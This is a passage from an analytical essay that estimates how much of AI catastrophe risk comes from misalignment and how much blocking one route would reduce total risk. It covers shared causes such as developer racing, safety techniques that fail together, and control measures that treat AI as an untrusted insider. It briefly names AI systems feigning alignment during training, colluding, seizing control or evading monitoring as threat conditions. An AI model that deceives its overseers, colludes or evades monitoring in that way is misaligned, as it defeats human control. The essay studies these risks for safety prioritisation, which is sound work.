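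The argument has a gap between steps 1 and 5. In the comments, a reader objects that a disjunctive case for doom must show that each failure would be enough to cause catastrophe even if everything else went well. The post shows only that nobody has solved the parts yet. The same reader thinks the 90% depends on further assumptions, such as that future AI systems won't care at all about human survival and that their goals will drive them to seize as much influence as they can. Another reader adds that AGI would have to arrive without enough warning for people to change course, and that no balance of power could form between several AI systems.

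The author replies that the warnings are already here but people have to act on them, and that nobody even claims to have a solution that would work for much more capable AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks alignment is nearly finished. It doesn't establish 90%, because a problem nobody knows how to solve in general may still be manageable in the particular systems people build.

The post also uses "alignment" broadly. In the comments, the author names the unsolved parts as outer alignment (giving an AI the right goals), inner alignment (making sure it really adopts them), misuse, and coordination in a world with many powerful AI systems. The last two are separate routes on most other lists. The post is therefore a reason to think that nearly all the risk comes from AI being powerful and imperfectly controlled. That is a weaker claim than saying nearly all of it comes from AI systems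 with aims their developers didn't intend. An alignment technique that solved only the first two parts would leave misuse and coordination unsolved.

Soares's more recent figure of at least 95% on current trends shows that extreme pessimism about AI didn't end in 2023. But the surveys give little support to the claim that misalignment accounts for almost all the risk. A share of half better fits the one survey that included the question, and four fifths is reasonable for people who take takeover especially seriously.

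### What blocking misalignment would remove

The table below uses those two shares, half and four fifths, and assumes that misalignment is independent of everything else. Shares are measured on the hazard scale, a logarithmic scale on which independent risks add up. A share on this scale matches an ordinary route share if overlapping catastrophes are attributed to whichever route causes catastrophe first and the routes keep the same relative sizes over time.

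| Total risk | Removal fraction, half share | Gain, half share | Removal fraction, 80% share | Gain, 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 5 points | 79% | 8 points |
| 50% | 41% | 21 points | 74% | 37 points |
| 90% | 24% | 22 points | 59% | 53 points |
| 99% | 9% | 9 points | 39% | 39 points |

At a total risk of 10%, the removal fraction is almost the same as the share, because two routes would rarely both cause a catastrophe. At 99%, a half share means misalignment has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe and so do all other routes combined, so blocking misalignment lowers the total risk by only 9 percentage points.

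The removal fraction falls steadily as total risk rises, but the gain in percentage points rises first and then falls. If misalignment has a half share, the gain peaks at 25 points, when total risk is 75%. If it has an 80% share, the gain peaks at about 53 points, when total risk is about 87%. Work on misalignment is therefore worth most, in percentage points, to people who think catastrophe is likely but not close to certain.

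### One project under each profile

Suppose a project would cut the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by a tenth. That is a lot for one project, but the gain from a smaller cut shrinks in proportion. This is what the project gains under each set of published figures, on the same assumptions as before:

| Source of the figures | Total risk | Misalignment's share | Gain from the project |
|---|---|---|---|
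| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, 2021 | 10% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| Ord, 2020 | 17% | at most 60% | at most 1 point |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress, 2026 | 15% | at most 67% | at most 1 point |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46% | 48% | 1.9 points |
| Forecasting group, 2022 | 38% | 82% | 3 points |
| The argument that misalignment is nearly everything, 2023 | 90% | nearly 100% | at most 9 points |

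*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports the 10% in the first row as the survey respondents' median estimate of total AI risk. Individual answers ran from 0.1% to 100%, and the median rose to about 25% assuming no directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. The rows also cover different periods and kinds of catastrophe, so small differences between them aren't meaningful.

Even the lowest figure, half a percentage point, would save about 40 million lives in expectation if every catastrophe meant extinction, counting only people alive today. The figure in the last row is the least robust. If misuse and poor coordination account for half of the hazard behind that 90%, the project lowers the risk by 2.2 percentage points instead of 9.

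### Whether the share or the total matters more

The largest gain in the table is about 18 times the smallest. Disagreements about the total and the share both contribute, but on these figures the total has more effect. If every row had a share of one half but kept its own total, the project would be worth between 0.5 and 2.2 points, a more than fourfold difference. If every row had a total of 10% but kept its own share, it would be worth between 0.5 and 1 point, about a twofold difference.

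Among pessimists, misalignment's share of the risk matters more than the total. If total risk is set to 90% in every row, the project reduces it by between 2 and 9 percentage points across the same range of shares. If misalignment has a half share, raising total risk from 50% to 90% hardly changes the gain from a full block, but raising the share to four fifths at a total of 90% more than doubles it. At Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, a full block would gain about 1 point with a half share and about 16 with a four-fifths share. At LeCun's end of the range, it would gain less than a hundredth of a point whatever the share.

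Which disagreement is worth resolving also depends on the decision at hand. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets needs to know the total risk, because it determines whether the project is worth a thousandth of a point or several points. A donor who has already decided to reduce AI risk mostly needs to know misalignment's share of the hazard. If misalignment accounts for 80% of the hazard and one other route for the rest, blocking misalignment gains about four times as much as blocking the other when total risk is 10%, and about nine times as much when it is 90%. If the two routes are equal, blocking either one gains the same amount at any total.

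## When routes share causes or affect one another

Routes to AI catastrophe are probably not independent. A company that hurries its safety testing is more likely to release a model that seeks power, and also more likely to release one that helps terrorists. Blocking one route can also make another more or less dangerous.

Without independence, the gain from blocking a route is still the probability that it would have caused a catastrophe and no other route would. But the standalone probabilities no longer determine that figure. Suppose misalignment and misuse each have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. The gain from blocking either one depends on how often they coincide:

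| How the routes coincide | Chance that both would cause catastrophe | Total risk | Gain from blocking either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| As often as independent routes | 25% | 75% | 25 points |
| Never | 0% | 100% | 50 points |

Total risk is lowest when the routes always coincide, because all the danger then falls in the same half of possible worlds. But in those worlds, blocking one route leaves another that is just as deadly.

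### The range of possible gains

Call the two routes' probabilities a and b. The gain from blocking A is a minus the overlap, which is the probability that both routes would cause catastrophe. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two probabilities. It can be zero unless a and b add up to more than 100%, in which case it is at least the excess. This gives two limits:

- The gain from blocking A is at least a − b, or zero if b is larger.
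- The gain from blocking A is at most a or 1 − b, whichever is smaller.

For routes at 40% and 20%, the results are:

| Overlap | Total risk | Gain from blocking the 40% route | Gain from blocking the 20% route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible (20%) | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Independent (8%) | 52% | 32 points | 12 points |
| None | 60% | 40 points | 20 points |

Blocking the larger route gains at least 20 points, because the smaller route can't cover all the worlds in which the larger one would cause catastrophe. In every row, blocking the larger route gains exactly 20 points more than blocking the smaller one, since the overlap reduces both gains equally. With only two routes, blocking the larger one is therefore better however they are related.

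A third route can reverse this. Suppose misalignment and war each have a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, always in the same worlds, and misuse has a 20% chance, always in different ones. Blocking only one of misalignment and war doesn't lower the chance of catastrophe, because the other still causes it in the same worlds, while blocking misuse lowers it by 20 points. With several routes, blocking one is guaranteed to lower the chance of catastrophe only if that route is more likely than all the others combined, and the guaranteed reduction is its probability minus the sum of theirs. The largest possible reduction is the smaller of the route's own probability and one minus the probability of the most likely other route.

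### Overdetermination without certainty

Blocking one route to catastrophe can make no difference even when no route is certain to cause one. If two routes each have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and either both would cause it or neither would, then blocking only one saves nobody. Every catastrophe is strictly overdetermined, because either route alone would have caused it. The simplest answer to the claim that blocking one route changes nothing is that hardly anyone thinks the other routes are certain to cause catastrophe. That answer is incomplete because it doesn't address routes that are correlated in this way.

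Someone who puts p(doom) at 50%, or even at 5%, can therefore consistently believe that work on one route is futile, if they also believe that every world that ends in catastrophe would get there by more than one route. This is a strong claim, because it rules out any world in which a single route causes the catastrophe. But even if routes coincide often but not always, blocking one can reduce the risk much less than the independent formula suggests.

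The remedy is to work on whatever makes the routes coincide. If both 50% routes require the same cause, removing that cause eliminates all 50 percentage points of risk.

### Racing between developers

Competition between AI developers may well be a cause that several routes share. A company that fears losing might cut the tests that would reveal misalignment, weaken its safeguards against misuse, and hand more decisions to AI. A government that fears a rival's lead has more reason to strike first.

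*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that competition amplifies AI risks in general. When one company cuts safety testing to release a product sooner, others face pressure to do the same, and news of a breakthrough can lead rivals to shorten planned evaluations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

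Sienicki and Sienicki treat the pathways to catastrophe as neither mutually exclusive nor independent. For example, competition may weaken safeguards, failures within organizations may give AI systems more access to the outside world, and misuse may involve AI that acts on its own. They offer no formula for combining the risks because it would require knowing how much the pathways overlap and depend on one another. They also warn that after blocking an essential step on one pathway, we can't tell how far overall risk has fallen without checking for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

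To see how much a shared cause can matter, suppose there is an even chance that developers race hard. If they do, misalignment and misuse each have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe. If they don't, each has a 10% chance. The routes are independent once it is settled whether there is a race. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but total risk is 59%, and these are the gains:

| Action | Total risk afterward | Gain |
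|---|---|---|
| Block misalignment or misuse | 50% | 9 points |
| Halve the chance of a race | 39% | 20 points |
| Prevent a race altogether | 19% | 40 points |

Halving the chance of a race gains more than twice as much as completely blocking either route. The table's method works for any shared cause. It applies the independent formula separately to worlds with and without the cause, then averages the results.

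Shared uncertainty can also make blocking one route less valuable than it would be if the routes were independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes very powerful, and that no route leads to catastrophe if it doesn't. If AI does become powerful, misalignment and misuse each have an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, so each has a 30% chance overall. Someone who treated the two 30% chances as independent would expect blocking one route to reduce the total risk by 21 percentage points, but the actual reduction is 12. Estimates that already assume powerful AI will arrive avoid this mistake.

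Whether anyone can slow a race is a separate question. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can race forever only if the risk is low, and they find it harder to keep to a moderate pace if they can hide their capabilities.

An experiment with people gives less reason to expect that danger will restrain a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different maximum levels of risk to themselves. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk or their attitudes to it. If developers behave the same way, better evidence of danger won't slow them much, and an agreement that keeps anyone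 from falling behind might do more. But an idealized game is weak evidence about how companies or governments would act, especially since a real catastrophe would also kill everyone outside the race.

### Humanity's general competence

Soares thinks humanity's problems with AI are connected mainly by how competently humanity handles them. His 2022 post as So8res lists many hurdles that humanity must clear to survive misalignment, and he anticipates the objection that one can't multiply the chances of clearing each, because a world that clears one is more likely to clear the others. He agrees, and says that no number of extra hurdles could push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

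A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of clearing each of ten hurdles. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all ten is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, it has a 95% chance of clearing each hurdle, and if not, just under 48%. The average chance for each hurdle is still 50%, but the chance of clearing all ten rises to about 3%.

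Nearly all of that 3% comes from the worlds where humanity is competent. Removing one hurdle would add only about 0.2 percentage points, while doubling the chance of competence to 10% would add about 3 points. Improving how institutions make decisions may therefore be worth more than completely solving any single problem on the list.

Soares isn't hopeful about such improvement. He points to the US government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He doubts that a warning from an AI accident would produce a better response. He also suspects that many people count on competence in fields they don't know well, so technical researchers who see trouble in their own field imagine that policymakers have things under control, and policymakers imagine the same of technical researchers.

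COVID-19 is a mixed example, however, because companies and governments also produced effective vaccines within a year. If competence varies that much between tasks, the hurdles are less closely related than Soares suggests, and solving them one at a time is worth more.

### Safety techniques that fail together

Shared causes lower the total risk from routes that are each enough for catastrophe, because they make the routes coincide more often, but they raise the risk when catastrophe requires every protection to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

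Dung and Mai then check seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. These include AI systems that pretend to be aligned during training, systems that collude, and sudden jumps in capability. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already build AI:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
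- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another AI system, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable system.

RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two techniques are vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. A company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques.

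Other combinations, such as debate and representation engineering, look better. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. In Dung and Mai's summary table, the only definite weakness these two techniques share is that a model might generalize from its training in a dangerous way. But Dung and Mai knew of nobody who had built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

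Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is tentative. It lists conditions in which techniques might fail but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are, so techniques with the same weaknesses might still rarely fail together. The analysis is also inconsistent in places. For example, Dung and Mai list the technique of iterated amplification in their table as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

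Their main recommendation still holds despite these problems. They advise researchers to favor techniques with unusual weaknesses, often even over more reliable ones. Suppose developers already have a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails half the time, independently of the first, cuts it to 5%.

The two techniques that Dung and Mai consider most promising on paper would also require developers to give up the most money or performance. They doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will do this. Slowing the race might therefore reduce the danger on several routes and also allow developers to use protections that don't all fail together.

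### How bad a side effect has to be

Blocking a route can do net harm if it makes the others sufficiently more dangerous. After a complete block, total risk is whatever risk the other routes now pose together. The block is therefore harmful only if that risk ends up above the total risk before the block. The amount by which the others can rise before this happens is:

break-even rise = total risk before the block − risk from the other routes before the block

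When there are two routes, blocking one does net harm if it raises the risk from the other by more than the block would have reduced total risk with no side effects. For independent routes at 40% and 20%, total risk is 52%. Blocking the 40% route therefore does net harm only if the risk from the other route rises from 20% to more than 52%, an increase of more than 32 points. If the 20% route is blocked instead, the threshold is 12 points, because the remaining route starts at 40%.

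These margins also depend on how much the routes overlap. If the routes coincide as often as possible, blocking the 20% route does not by itself reduce the total risk, so any rise in the other route makes things worse. The margin for blocking the 40% route is then 20 points. If the routes never coincide, the margin is 20 points for blocking the 20% route and 40 points for blocking the 40% route.

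Most projects reduce a route's probability without eliminating it, which leaves less room for side effects. For independent routes, these are the break-even points:

| Fraction of the route removed | If the project targets the 40% route, the other can rise from 20% to | If the project targets the 20% route, the other can rise from 40% to |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 25% | 41.5% |
| One half | 40% | 46.7% |
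| All of it | 52% | 52% |

A small project that lowers the risk from route A by one percentage point breaks even if it raises the risk from route B by (1 − b)/(1 − a) points. In this example, a one-point cut to the 40% route offsets a rise of about 1.33 points in the 20% route, while a one-point cut to the 20% route offsets a rise of only 0.75 points in the 40% route.

Blocking one route can also make another less dangerous. If aligned AI were better at refusing dangerous requests, solving alignment might cut the chance of catastrophe from misuse from 20% to 15%. Blocking the 40% route would then reduce the total risk by 37 percentage points instead of 32.

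Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some interventions look harmful when they aren't, because they change the mix of disasters that remain. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recoverable civilization-scale catastrophe and a 20% chance of a permanent one, and an intervention reduces these to 5% and 15%. Any catastrophe that still happens is now more likely to be permanent (75% instead of 50%), but the overall chance of a permanent catastrophe has fallen.

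### Alignment work that speeds up AI

Nielsen's example of alignment work with a harmful side effect is RLHF, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. RLHF made ChatGPT far more polite than earlier chatbots. This helped make ChatGPT hugely successful, and that success helped start a heavily funded race toward superintelligence. Nielsen expects the pattern to continue, with each improvement in alignment making more powerful AI easier to sell.

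He calls most alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway to get AI that pleases customers and governments. They have much less reason to pay to stop the spread of dangerous technologies. In a postscript from June 2025, he concludes that one more person should almost never work on alignment, and would do more good working on governance, defenses or slowing AI down. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

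The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence ends up in control of the world, alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that he doesn't deny this, but thinks alignment is one goal among several and that companies will supply plenty of it. He also suspects that alignment work has made a single dominant system less likely but has sped up progress toward superintelligence. His argument is therefore about extra alignment work, and doesn't imply that the world would be safer with none.

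*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) makes a narrower version of the argument. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to allow deployment until they are solved. Solving an obvious problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice or understand. Dai recommends making those hidden problems obvious, which would be almost as good as solving them.

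A commenter on Dai's post doubts that leaders wait for obvious problems to be solved. About a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If developers would deploy anyway, solving an obvious problem removes a danger without bringing deployment forward much. But the commenter's point also weakens Dai's proposal, since leaders who ignore obvious problems may not stop for hidden ones that somebody has made obvious. The point is also a weaker reply to Nielsen, because RLHF made ChatGPT more attractive to customers whether or not executives had been waiting for it.

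Dai also discusses Christiano's defense of RLHF, which is that researchers may need to align current models first to learn how to align much more capable ones. If so, they cannot solve the harder problem without causing some of the acceleration.

Nobody in this debate estimates both the reduction in misalignment risk and the increase in other risks, which is what the break-even test requires. But the exchange rate helps to explain the disagreement. If misalignment has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe and the other routes have a 20% chance, alignment work does net harm only if it adds more than 1.33 points to the others for each point it takes off misalignment. If misalignment has a 10% chance and the others 40%, the threshold is 0.67 points. People who share Nielsen's view that the main danger is the power of superintelligence, whoever controls it, should therefore be less tolerant of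 side effects. (Faster progress could also leave less time to solve misalignment, so the reduction in misalignment risk has to be the net figure.)

### AI that obeys its users

Seth Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how successful alignment could lead to a different disaster. Herd expects developers to use alignment techniques to build AGI that follows orders. Unless someone stops such AGI from spreading, many people will then command AGIs that can improve themselves. Whoever attacks first would probably win, which favors ruthless owners over those who hope for peace.

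After discussing the essay with readers, Herd added that the danger is obvious enough that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop others from getting it, even if that was risky. This might prevent the war, but it would leave a handful of people with enormous power, which is another route to catastrophe.

Herd's argument is a reason to expect a smaller gain from alignment, but it isn't enough to show that alignment does net harm. A war between owners of obedient AI can happen only if alignment succeeds. Suppose alignment fails 40% of the time and leads to catastrophe whenever it does, and a third of the worlds where it succeeds end in such a war. War then has a 20% chance overall, and total risk is 60%. Solving alignment raises the chance of war to 33%, because every world now has obedient AI, but total risk still falls by 27 points. The gain would be zero only if war were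 certain wherever alignment succeeded. Showing net harm would require a further claim, such as Nielsen's that alignment work also makes powerful AI arrive sooner or spread further.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), two of whom also wrote *AI Survival Stories*, argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures could backfire even without making any other route more dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't keep her from falling. Giving her the chalk could turn a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

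1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety could improve fast enough to prevent failure altogether. First, every safety measure relies on people and devices that can fail. Second, destruction doesn't require the ever finer control that near-perfect safety does. Third, even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, it will sometimes fall behind, and a brief lapse does more damage when AI is more powerful.

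The argument can still hold if its first premise is uncertain. If an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one 100 million, a measure that prevents the early failure but risks the late one saves lives on balance only if the chance of the late failure is below 0.01%.

The larger problem is that this comparison ignores what happens after the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack larger but is still right. They answer that later AI disasters, unlike the terrorist's attacks, aren't fixed in advance. An early accident might lead people to take precautions, and AI that seems safe might attract funding that hastens the final disaster.

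The argument against safety measures therefore depends on early accidents making later catastrophes less likely. Cappelen and colleagues themselves call it somewhat naive to expect that a serious failure would end dangerous AI development forever, and a milder one seems even less likely to. But even a small chance of this would matter. If total risk is 52% and an early accident would have a one-in-ten chance of ending dangerous AI development for good, preventing the accident gives up about 5 percentage points of risk reduction. To make up for that, a safety measure would have to reduce the risk of the final catastrophe by at least as much in some other way.

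Some measures might do so. Cappelen and colleagues grant that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because they make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab as she falls. An alignment method that still works on much more powerful AI systems would be more like handles than chalk.

One reader in the LessWrong thread *ai safety a climb to armageddon* objects that the climber analogy fits poorly with what some safety advocates propose, because they mainly want to pause or halt AI development, which would stop the climber from going any higher. Another reader thinks the argument makes an excellent point and admits that it counts against their own alignment methods, but adds that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising methods. If developers will go ahead without safety methods, withholding those methods won't stop AI from becoming more powerful.

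## How reliable the judgment is that one route dominates

The case for concentrating on the largest route depends on having identified it correctly. People can misidentify it if they draw the categories in a way that makes one route look bigger than it is, or if a route tops their list only because they overestimated it.

### How the categories are drawn

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviews published overviews of the subject and calls their categories fairly subjective. The schemes in that review have anywhere from two categories to six. These three show how much the choice matters:

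- NAVER, a South Korean internet company, uses two categories, loss of control and misuse, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).
- *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses three, based on who bears most of the responsibility: people (misuse), the AI system itself (misalignment), or nobody in particular (systemic risk).
- At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use four. Misuse means that a user has bad intentions. Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. Mistakes are harms the system didn't foresee, and structural risks come from many people or systems interacting, with no single one at fault.

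Suppose someone believes that if AI causes a catastrophe, there is a 30% chance that a single AI system deliberately took control. There is a 35% chance that many systems, each with goals slightly different from what people wanted, gradually pushed humans out of power. There is a 10% chance that an AI system made a terrible mistake, and a 25% chance that people used AI to cause the catastrophe on purpose. Here is how those beliefs look under each scheme:

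| Scheme | Category closest to misalignment | Its share | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVER | Loss of control | 75% | Misuse, 25% |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misalignment | 40% | Systemic risk, 35% |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | 30% | Structural risks, 35% |

The same person could therefore report that misalignment dominates, that it is narrowly ahead, or that it comes second. Readers could easily treat NAVER's loss of control category as misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that writers often closely link the two, even though loss of control can have many other causes. Schemes can differ even when both have four categories. Sienicki and Sienicki list misalignment and harmful human use, but have organizational failure and competitive deployment instead of mistakes and structural risks.

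Some catastrophes belong in several categories at once. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines Bob, a business owner deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. It would make his company thrive, but he suspects that such systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He and many others buy them anyway, and the systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. This outcome is misalignment because the AI systems wanted it, and also misuse because Bob knowingly chose it. It may also have been an accident for the lawmakers who left the choice to him. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

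Bob's catastrophe requires both a misaligned AI and a willing buyer, so removing either prevents it, which is the reverse of overdetermination. If such cases make up 20 percentage points of total risk, someone dividing the risk by route might assign 10 points to misalignment and 10 to misuse. But blocking either route would lower total risk by all 20 points, provided no other route causes a catastrophe instead.

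### The AI Safety Camp tree

*We made a map of the doom debate* describes a map made at AI Safety Camp 2026, a program that organizes people into research teams. The map divides risk using a tree of yes-or-no questions, rather than into misalignment and misuse. The first question is whether AI makes the danger worse. If it does, the next is whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several. If it comes from one, the next questions are whether that system has an internal model of the danger, and then whether it expects the danger to happen.

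If the example above were split by whether one system or several are involved, the single system that takes control would go on one side and the many systems that push humans out would go on the other. A reader couldn't tell from either side how much of the danger comes from misalignment. A terrorist's AI that understands what a virus is for could even end up on the same branch as an AI that takes over for its own purposes.

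The team wanted a structure that people with any view of AI could accept and use to find where they disagree. Some readers still objected to its questions. One thought the last two were irrelevant to forecasting and would have preferred to ask how hard alignment is and whether governments will agree to a strong ban. One of the tree's creators replied that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. In *are we locked into p doom*, another participant in the project describes a different tree that members also worked on together, which divided the causes of dangerous AI into the model's own capacity and its external environment.

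Before drawing the tree, the team hadn't thought much about powerful AI that is otherwise aligned but makes a catastrophic mistake. Drawing it led them to consider this possibility, and they then judged it significantly more likely. A route can therefore look small because nobody has given it a separate category.

### Which boundaries are useful

A category is useful in the gain formula only if some body of work could block it. "Danger from a single AI system" doesn't meet this condition, since no research program would block every such danger without affecting other dangers.

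Shah and colleagues come closest to passing this test, because they deliberately group dangers that similar measures could address. They separate misuse from misalignment because defending against a hostile person is different from defending against a hostile AI. But they say that structural risks often each need their own solution. In the example, structural risks have the largest share, at 35%, but nobody could fund one project to block them all. They are better treated as several smaller routes, which would put misalignment back in first place.

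Misalignment has to pass the same test. Suppose it has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe and everything else has an independent 10% chance. Total risk is 82%, and blocking all misalignment would lower it to 10%, a gain of 72 points. Now suppose misalignment consists of four equal, independent problems, each of which needs its own solution. Each then has about a 33% chance of causing catastrophe, and solving them one after another has these effects:

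| Problems solved | Total risk | Gain from the latest solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – |
| One | 73% | 9 points |
| Two | 60% | 13 points |
| Three | 40% | 20 points |
| Four | 10% | 30 points |

Solving the first problem gains only an eighth of the 72 points, because catastrophe is overdetermined within the dominant route too. In 73% of the cases where that problem would have caused a catastrophe, one of the other three problems or another route causes one anyway.

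Misalignment may well consist of separate problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes three: systems that follow their instructions literally but not as intended, systems that behave well until they are capable enough to pursue other goals, and systems that improve themselves faster than people can understand or control. Better instructions might solve the first problem without helping much with the other two.

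Even so, blocking everything outside misalignment gains only 2 points, while solving one of the four problems gains more than four times as much. Solving one problem would gain less than 2 points only if misalignment consisted of at least sixteen equal problems.

One method may also work against several problems. Solving two of the four at once would gain 22 points. Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defense that doesn't depend on why a system is misaligned. Developers would treat the AI as an untrusted insider, limit what it can access and monitor what it does. If this stopped half of all misaligned takeovers, the risk from misalignment would fall from 80% to 40%. That would gain 36 points, four times as much as solving one problem completely.

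Methods like these could reduce misuse too. Shah and colleagues also recommend monitoring and access restrictions against malicious users, and *Misalignment or misuse?* describes AI control methods as important for preventing people from misusing aligned AGI. The main doubt is whether these methods would keep working as AI becomes more capable. The DeepMind plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future research. If a much more capable system could evade the monitoring, all four problems would become dangerous again at the same time.

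### Why the largest estimate is probably too high

Suppose two routes each have a 30% chance of causing catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know this estimates each chance separately and is equally likely to get 15% or 45%. Each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is 45% unless both are 15%, which happens one time in four, so it averages 37.5%.

Half of the time, one estimate is 45% and the other is 15%. Blocking the route estimated at 45% then seems to gain 4.6 times as much under the odds rule as blocking the other, although the two gains are equal.

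Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, even if the estimates have no bias overall. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that this doesn't make the choice itself a bad one. The mistake is to expect the chosen option to be as good as its estimate.

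The option that looks best is overestimated less when the options really are far apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options, measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. If all three are equally good, the estimate for the option that looks best is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If they are one standard deviation apart, it is too high by 0.54, and people pick the best option 73% of the time. If they are two standard deviations apart, it is too high by 0.21, and people pick the best option 92% of the time.

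If one route is larger than the others by much more than the likely error in the estimates, people are unlikely to misidentify it. When routes are close in size, people will often pick the wrong one as the largest, but blocking it is then nearly as useful. It is a worse mistake to believe that one of these routes dominates and ignore the rest, when splitting the effort could achieve more.

### A simulation with a hundred threats

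The blogger titotal thinks the curse has badly distorted estimates of existential risk. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity. The simulation has four steps:

1. It draws a true probability of extinction for each threat from a power-law distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. No value is below one in ten million, and a probability ten times higher is about ten times less common.
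2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the threat's true probability.
4. It repeats the whole process several thousand times.

The researcher overestimated the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. Typically, they believed it had a 1% chance of ending humanity when the true chance was around one in a million.

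titotal then changed the assumptions one at a time. With 10 threats instead of 100, the top threat was too high by a factor of about 1,000. Each extra factor of ten in the typical error multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Even when the researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still about ten times too high. The overestimate disappeared only when several assumptions changed together, for instance with few threats, smaller errors, a few threats far larger than the rest and a strong bias against predicting doom.

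The most serious objection is that the starting assumptions produce the result. A reader, dan.pandori, pointed out that the true risks in the simulation differ by a factor of around 100 while the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, so the top estimate is bound to be mostly error. In response, titotal ran a version in which the true risks differed by seven orders of magnitude and the errors were somewhat smaller, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

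Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model almost rules out high-probability threats from the start, and that its simulated researcher never learns from new evidence. titotal grants that the power law is the part most likely to be wrong. It comes from things like earthquakes, wars and asteroid impacts, where small events far outnumber large ones, and nobody can check whether the probabilities of different kinds of extinction follow the same pattern. The simulation shows that large errors can dominate a ranking, but it gives little reason to divide any particular estimate by 60,000.

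### How much of this applies to AI routes

A breakdown of AI risk typically has about five routes instead of a hundred, and its author probably misjudges their relative sizes by much less than a factor of 100. If five routes are equally likely and estimates are usually within a factor of two of the truth, the largest estimate will typically be about 2.2 times too high. If estimates are usually within a factor of three, it will be about 3.5 times too high. With errors as large as those in the simulation, it would be about 180 times too high, so the size of the errors matters far more here than the number of routes.

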